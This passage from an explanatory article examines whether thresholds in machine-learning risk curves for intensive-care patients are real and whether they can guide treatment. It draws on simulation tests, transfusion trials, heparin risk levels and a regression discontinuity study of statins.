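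A small p-value doesn't mean that the threshold comes from the disease. Jumps caused by filling in missing values with the average, or by treatment cutoffs, can also produce very small p-values because they appear in the real outcomes but not in the simulated ones.

### Where researchers have used this method

Hansen's test for a bend in the debt data also simulates outcomes without a threshold and repeats the search, but it uses a straight line and a segmented regression. With machine-learning models and PD curves, this kind of simulation is an established way to test for interactions. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) fits a model without interactions, draws new outcomes from it, and reruns the original procedure to see how much interaction appears by chance. In an artificial dataset with 5,000 observations and 100 features, ten simulated datasets were enough to identify the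 five features that truly interacted and to rule out the next five.

*Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes software that does this automatically, also using ten simulated datasets by default. Ten runs give a rough idea of what chance can produce, but the smallest p-value they can give is 1/11, or about .09. A threshold test at the 5% level needs at least 19 runs.

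Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve and found false jumps in two tree-based GAMs. This was close to a threshold test, but they were comparing types of model rather than testing a particular jump.

Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test. They hide the real ICE plot among 19 plots from simulated data without an interaction, and ask a viewer to pick the one that looks different. A correct choice gives a p-value of 1/20, or .05. In data on 156 patients treated for depression with either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, the real plot was easy to identify, which suggests that the better treatment depends on the patient. In a dataset on white wine, the real plot was easy to confuse with one of the others.

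Goldstein and colleagues leave other uses of the test to future work, but it would work well for checking thresholds. A research team could make 19 PD plots from data simulated so that risk changes smoothly, add the real plot, and show all 20 to a colleague who hasn't seen it. If the colleague can't tell which plot is real, the team has little reason to report a threshold based on it.

### A lactate threshold of 4.0 mmol/L

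Suppose researchers have lactate measurements for 2,000 intensive-care patients, 300 of whom died. They decide in advance to use the steepest-rise rule. The PD curve from their XGBoost model rises by 0.40 in log-odds at 4.0 mmol/L, and they run the checks before writing the paper.

| Check | Result | Supports a threshold at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients nearby | 27 of 180 died between 3.5 and 4.0 (15%), and 36 of 150 between 4.0 and 4.5 (24%) | Yes |
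| Other curves | ALE rises by 0.35, and nearly all ICE curves jump | Yes |
| 200 bootstrap refits | Middle 90% of thresholds from 2.6 to 5.2; 86 refits within 0.25 of 4.0 | No |
| Spline GAM | Steady rise from 2 to 6, with the same AUC as XGBoost | No |
| 500 simulations without a threshold | 60 jumps of 0.40 or more, p = .12 | No |

The jump doesn't come from a handful of patients or from unrealistic combinations of values. But the two death rates differ by 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.4, and the researchers noticed the difference only after searching the whole curve. Fewer than half of the refits put the threshold near 4.0, and a jump this large often appears even when risk changes smoothly.

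The researchers then add a real jump of 0.40 at 4.0 mmol/L to the smooth model and simulate again. Their test detects it in only 45% of the runs. The study is therefore too small to rule out a jump, and reporting that none exists would be wrong.

They can report that predicted risk rises with lactate, and that the rise could be steepest anywhere from about 2.6 to 5.2 mmol/L. They should also give the p-value of .12 and the 45% detection rate, and leave 4.0 mmol/L out of the abstract.

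## Can a risk threshold tell clinicians when to act?

Even if a larger lactate study passed every check and showed that the risk of death jumps at 4.0 mmol/L, doctors still wouldn't know whether to treat a patient whose lactate is 4.5. That depends on how much the treatment would change the patient's risk, which a model that predicts deaths does not estimate.

### Risk jumps at 4, but treatment helps from 6

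With $u(v)$ and $t(v)$ again standing for the untreated and treated risk at a test value $v$, the benefit of treatment is

$$B(v) = u(v) - t(v)$$

If only deaths matter, the action threshold is the value at which $B$ rises above zero. If the treatment is also unpleasant or expensive, $B$ has to be large enough to justify the discomfort or expense.

Suppose the untreated risk is 5% below a lactate of 4 mmol/L and 15% at or above it. A hypothetical drug kills 3 of every 100 patients who take it, but also prevents 0.5 deaths per 100 patients for each mmol/L of lactate.

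| Lactate (mmol/L) | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Lives saved per 1,000 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 7% | −20 |
| Just below 4 | 5% | 6% | −10 |
| 4 | 15% | 16% | −10 |
| 6 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 8 | 15% | 14% | +10 |

Risk triples at 4 mmol/L, but the drug does the same net harm on both sides of that value. This could happen if the extra deaths come from a complication that the drug doesn't affect. The drug starts to help at 6, where the risk curve is flat. Doctors who treated everyone above 4 would harm the patients between 4 and 6.

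The two thresholds can also coincide. If the drug prevented a fifth of all deaths but killed 2 in every 100 patients treated, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused at an untreated risk of 10%. Risk jumps past 10% at 4 mmol/L, so treatment would start to help there too. But nobody could know this without knowing the drug's benefit and harm as well as the risk curve.

### Turning a risk into a treatment rule

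Preventing blood clots in hospital patients is an example of where those numbers come from. Low-dose heparin prevents clots but causes bleeding, so guidelines recommend it only for patients at high risk of a clot, without defining "high". *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to choose the risk level that counts as high, using records of 47,889 patients from ten American hospitals.

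| How to choose the level | Clot risk | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit exceeds harm, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35% |
| Benefit is worth the cost | 1.0% | 30% |
| Risk at which doctors treated half of patients | 1.25% | 26% |
| Clot rate at the cutoff of a common risk score | 1.5% | 19% |
| Doctors' answers to a survey | 5.4% | Under 4% |

The 0.3% and 1.0% levels come from a decision model that weighs clots against bleeding and other harms. The 1.0% level also depends on valuing a year of life in full health at $100,000. Mittman and colleagues predicted what would happen at each level from the results of randomized trials, in which heparin reduced clots by 46% and increased major bleeding by 65%.

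The Youden index gave nearly the same answer as the cost calculation, but this was luck. It measures only how well a cutoff separates patients with clots from patients without them, so it would still be 0.9% if heparin caused ten times as much bleeding. (King and colleagues used the same index to choose one of their risk levels for joint replacement.)

### When a partial dependence curve shows cause and effect

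A PD curve can sometimes estimate what would happen if someone changed the feature. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that Friedman's formula is identical to the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 to estimate the effects of interventions from observational data:

$$E[Y \mid do(x_j = v)] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n E\big[Y \mid x_j = v,\ x^{(i)}_{\setminus j}\big]$$

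Here $Y$ is the outcome, and $do(x_j = v)$ means that someone sets the feature to $v$, instead of merely observing that value. If the model accurately predicts the probability of the outcome, the right-hand side is the PD curve. It equals the left-hand side if the other features in the model meet two conditions:

- None of them is an effect of feature $j$.
- Together they block every back-door path, meaning every route through which a common cause could link feature $j$ to the outcome.

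Zhao and Hastie call this "a fairly strong requirement". There must also be real patients with the combinations of values that the formula uses. The combination of high creatinine and normal urea was a problem for this reason.

A PD plot can mislead when the feature affects other features in the model. Suppose that lowering blood pressure protects the kidneys, which lowers creatinine. A PD plot for blood pressure leaves every patient's creatinine as recorded, so the curve omits any benefit that comes through the kidneys. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that PD plots show only a feature's direct effect on the model's predictions. It proposes a plot of the total effect, in which the other features respond to the change, but drawing one requires a model of which features affect which.

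Zhao and Hastie found a possible threshold when they fitted three kinds of model to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. The PD curves suggested that air pollution hardly affected prices until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where prices dropped. Zhao and Hastie assumed that pollution doesn't cause the other features, such as crime and distance from the city center, but they write that the drop could still come from a common cause missing from the data and needs further investigation.

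### Can an intensive-care model meet the conditions?

*Interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of 28-day mortality* describes a typical clinical model, which uses XGBoost to predict death in patients with sepsis and a clotting disorder. The paper presents SHAP explanations as a basis for early treatment. The model's 17 features include age, mean blood pressure, highest lactate, highest urea, lowest platelet count and the highest SOFA score, which measures organ failure.

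Suppose a doctor wants to use the PD curve for blood pressure to decide how far to raise a patient's pressure. Low pressure deprives organs of blood, which can raise lactate and urea. It also raises the SOFA score, because blood pressure is one of the score's components. The PD calculation would change the patient's pressure but leave lactate, urea and the SOFA score unchanged, so the model fails the condition about effects.

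It almost certainly fails the other condition too. A severe infection can lower blood pressure and also kill in other ways, but none of the features records where the infection is, how long it went untreated or what other diseases the patient has. Removing lactate, urea and the SOFA score would help with the first problem but worsen this one, because those features also indicate how sick the patient was to begin with. Measuring them before the blood pressure would be better, but that isn't possible in a model built on whole-day summaries, which don't keep the order of the measurements.

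Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, write that the assumptions for a causal reading typically hold for at most one feature in a model. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients with known causes of kidney disease and trained XGBoost to predict it. The model was accurate on new patients, with an AUC of 0.80, but its SHAP values were a poor guide to causes:

| Feature | True effect on kidney disease | SHAP result | Reason |
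|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | None | Most important feature | Diabetes causes both, and the model has no feature for diabetes |
| Smoking | Raises risk through high blood pressure | Least important feature | The model already includes blood pressure |
| Age | Raises risk | Older patients get lower predictions | All the patients are in the hospital, and older people have more other reasons to be there |

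A doctor who took the insulin result as advice would stop a treatment that patients need. Choosing different features can't easily fix the age result, because it comes from which people are in the data. These were yes-or-no and directional effects, but a threshold on a curve needs the same assumptions. González-Nóvoa and colleagues describe their alarm limits as values at which a variable "becomes harmful", which is a causal claim that their plots can't support.

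### Low hemoglobin and blood transfusion

Hemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and doctors can raise it with a transfusion. Patients with low hemoglobin die more often. *Anemia and blood transfusion in a surgical intensive care unit* gives death rates for 5,564 patients after they left intensive care but before they left the hospital. The rates were 7.3% for patients with a hemoglobin below 7 g/dL, 7.8% from 7 to 9, 4.0% from 9.1 to 11 and 3.8% above 11.

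These rates suggest a risk threshold at 9 g/dL, but they don't show that doctors should keep hemoglobin above that value. Patients who entered intensive care with a hemoglobin below 9 were also sicker on two severity scores, so low hemoglobin may partly be a sign of severe illness. Transfusions also carry risks, including fluid overload and infection.

Comparing patients who did and didn't receive blood wouldn't settle the question, because doctors give blood to patients they are worried about. *Impact of red blood cell transfusion on clinical outcomes after cardiovascular surgery*, a meta-analysis of such comparisons, warns about this bias and states that its results don't support any particular transfusion threshold.

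Researchers therefore ran randomized trials. *A Multicenter, Randomized, Controlled Clinical Trial of Transfusion Requirements in Critical Care* (Hébert, Wells and colleagues, 1999) reports the TRICC trial, which enrolled 838 patients with a hemoglobin of 9 g/dL or less in 25 Canadian intensive care units. Doctors gave one group blood only when hemoglobin fell below 7, and the other group whenever it fell below 10. Average hemoglobin was 8.5 in the first group and 10.7 in the second.

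Within 30 days, 23.3% of the group with more hemoglobin died, compared with 18.7% of the group that received less blood. The group with more hemoglobin should have done better if low hemoglobin was killing these patients and transfusion could prevent it. The difference in deaths could be due to chance (p = .11), partly because slow recruitment ended the trial at about half its planned size. But a large benefit from the higher trigger is very unlikely, since the 95% interval runs from about 1 percentage point in its favor to 10 points against it.

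Hébert and colleagues made a possible exception for patients with a heart attack or unstable angina, whose hearts are already short of oxygen. *Restrictive or Liberal Transfusion Strategy in Myocardial Infarction and Anemia* (Carson and Brooks, 2023) reports the MINT trial, which tested this exception in 3,504 patients with a heart attack and a hemoglobin below 10. Doctors kept one group's hemoglobin at 10 or above. In the other group, they could give blood when hemoglobin fell below 8 and were strongly advised to do so below 7.

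| Outcome within 30 days | Lower trigger | Higher trigger | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or another heart attack | 16.9% | 14.5% | 1.15 (0.99 to 1.34) |
| Death from any cause | 9.9% | 8.3% | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.47) |
| Death from heart disease | 5.5% | 3.2% | 1.74 (1.26 to 2.40) |

The main result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the intervals don't correct for testing several outcomes. But the results lean toward the higher trigger, the opposite of TRICC's. EMJ's *Liberal Transfusion Strategy After a Heart Attack* summarizes a later analysis, which estimates that using the higher trigger in 200 such patients would prevent about five deaths or heart attacks and cause one extra case of heart failure.

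*Restrictive versus Liberal Transfusion in Myocardial Infarction* (Carson, Fergusson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 4,311 patients from four trials. Death or another heart attack occurred in 15.4% of patients with the lower trigger and 13.8% with the higher one, a difference that again could be due to chance. The paper also reports an 8% higher death rate over six months with the lower trigger, with a 95% interval from 5% to 11%. That interval looks too narrow, because a standard calculation with roughly 850 deaths gives an interval from about 6% lower to 23% higher.

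### One hemoglobin value, several action thresholds

The October 2025 update of Cochrane's *Is it safe to use lower blood counts (haemoglobin levels)* is the newest pooled analysis of transfusion triggers in all kinds of patients. It covers 61 trials with 27,639 adults. Most of the trials compared a haemoglobin trigger of 7 to 8 g/dL with one of 9 to 10 g/dL. The lower trigger reduced the share of patients who received blood by 42%, with no clear change in 30-day deaths (risk ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.90 to 1.14).

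The best trigger seems to depend on the patient's illness:

- With bleeding in the stomach or intestines, fewer patients died with the lower trigger (risk ratio 0.63, interval 0.42 to 0.95).
- With a severe brain injury, more patients had a poor neurological outcome with the lower trigger (risk ratio 1.14, interval 1.05 to 1.22).
- With a heart attack, several guidelines now suggest the higher trigger. Saifee, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Current advances in 2025*, note that these recommendations are conditional because the evidence is uncertain.

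The benefit of a higher transfusion trigger may vary even among heart attack patients. Healio's *No difference between liberal, restrictive transfusion strategies in acute MI, anemia* (2023) reports that in MINT the lower trigger raised the risk of death or another heart attack by 32% in patients whose heart attack came from a blocked artery. It made no difference in patients whose hearts needed more oxygen than the blood could supply, without a new blockage. This subgroup result needs confirmation. If it is right, two heart attack patients with a hemoglobin of 8.5 g/dL can need different treatment, depending on the cause of the heart attack, and a curve of risk against hemoglobin would not show this.

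Trials also don't settle the exact value. TRICC and MINT each compared two policies, so neither shows whether 8 g/dL is better than 7.5 or 9. *Effect of Four Hemoglobin Transfusion Threshold Strategies* used the MINT data to estimate outcomes with transfusion triggers of 7, 8, 9 and 10 g/dL. According to NEJM Journal Watch, none of the differences reached statistical significance, so six years of recruitment at 144 hospitals had not produced enough data to choose between neighboring values.

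### Comparing patients on either side of an existing cutoff

If doctors already use a cutoff, researchers can estimate the treatment's effect without a new trial, using a method called regression discontinuity. Patients just below and just above the cutoff should be nearly identical, except that more of those above it receive the treatment. A jump in outcomes at the cutoff is then an estimate of the effect.

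Since a treatment cutoff makes risk jump by the change in the share treated times the benefit, dividing the jump by that change gives the treatment's effect:

$$\text{effect of treatment} = \frac{\text{jump in outcome at the cutoff}}{\text{jump in share treated at the cutoff}}$$

If the death rate drops by 1 percentage point at a cutoff where the share of patients treated rises by 20 points, treatment lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to patients near the cutoff whose treatment depends on which side they are on.

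*Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* (Scott, Redaniel and colleagues, 2022) used the method to look for side effects of statins, which lower cholesterol. Between 2008 and 2014, British guidelines recommended statins for people with a QRISK score of at least 20, meaning a 20% predicted risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Among 31,649 patients with scores from 10 to 30, doctors prescribed statins to 9.7% of those with a score of 19 and 18.1% of those with a score of 20. In the practices that followed the cutoff more closely, the share rose from 13.3% to 32.7%. The main analysis used the 11,758 patients in those practices.

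The method works only if nothing else changes at the cutoff, so the researchers ran several checks. They found no sign that doctors had nudged scores over the cutoff, and age, sex and earlier cholesterol showed no clear break at 20. Hospital admissions for injuries and poisoning, which statins shouldn't affect, didn't jump there either. The method also detected the expected drop in total cholesterol from statins, estimated at 1.33 mmol/L (95% interval 0.73 to 1.93), similar to the result of randomized trials.

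These are the estimates for illness and death:

| Outcome | Change due to statins (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | +3.2 | −4.0 to +10.4 |
| Muscle pain or inflammation | +1.7 | −2.4 to +5.7 |
| Liver disease | +0.6 | −1.7 to +2.8 |
| Cardiovascular disease | +4.2 | −2.1 to +10.5 |
| Death | −3.6 | −10.1 to +2.8 |

The intervals are too wide to support Scott and colleagues' conclusion that statins have little effect on any of the harms. Randomized trials found that statins raise the share of people with diabetes by about 0.4 percentage points, and this study could have missed an effect twenty times as large. The intervals are wide because the share treated rose by only about 18 percentage points at the cutoff. Estimating the effect of treatment therefore means dividing each jump by 0.18, which makes its uncertainty more than five times as large.

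Regression discontinuity can show whether a cutoff is in roughly the right place. At a well-chosen cutoff, treatment should be only just worthwhile. If patients there benefit a lot, patients slightly below it probably would too, so the cutoff should be lower. But the method can't find the best cutoff if that is far from the current one. British guidelines have since lowered the QRISK cutoff from 20 to 10, and doctors can learn little from patients with scores near 20 about whether those with a score of 10 should take statins.

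### What a plotted threshold is good for

A plot can suggest a hypothesis about treatment. In the sepsis model of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the plot rises sharply at a lactate of about 2 mmol/L. A trial could test whether early fluids help patients above that level more than patients below it, but the rise by itself is no guide to giving fluids.

PD and ICE curves are also useful for auditing a model, because they show directly what the model does. *E-CatBoost*, which describes a model of deaths in intensive care, recommends them for debugging and validation. An auditor who sees predicted risk fall at very high creatinine can ask whether the model has learned the effect of dialysis, and whether the hospital should use the model to decide who gets a bed. A model with a strange curve can still predict well. Carriero and colleagues point out that the reversed age effect in their simulation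 was correct for hospital patients and could improve predictions in similar hospitals.

Finally, a plotted threshold can help researchers choose which values to test. Hébert and colleagues based their transfusion triggers on a survey of Canadian doctors and a pilot study, and a well-checked risk curve could add to such evidence. But a trial shouldn't enroll only patients beyond the risk threshold. In the invented-drug example, a trial of patients with lactate spread evenly from 4 to 8 mmol/L would find no overall effect, because the harm below 6 would cancel the benefit above it. Enrolling patients across a wider range and estimating the benefit at each level could reveal the action threshold at 6.

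Such a trial would need about 39,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, even if every patient had a lactate of 8, where the drug lowers the risk of death from 15% to 14%.
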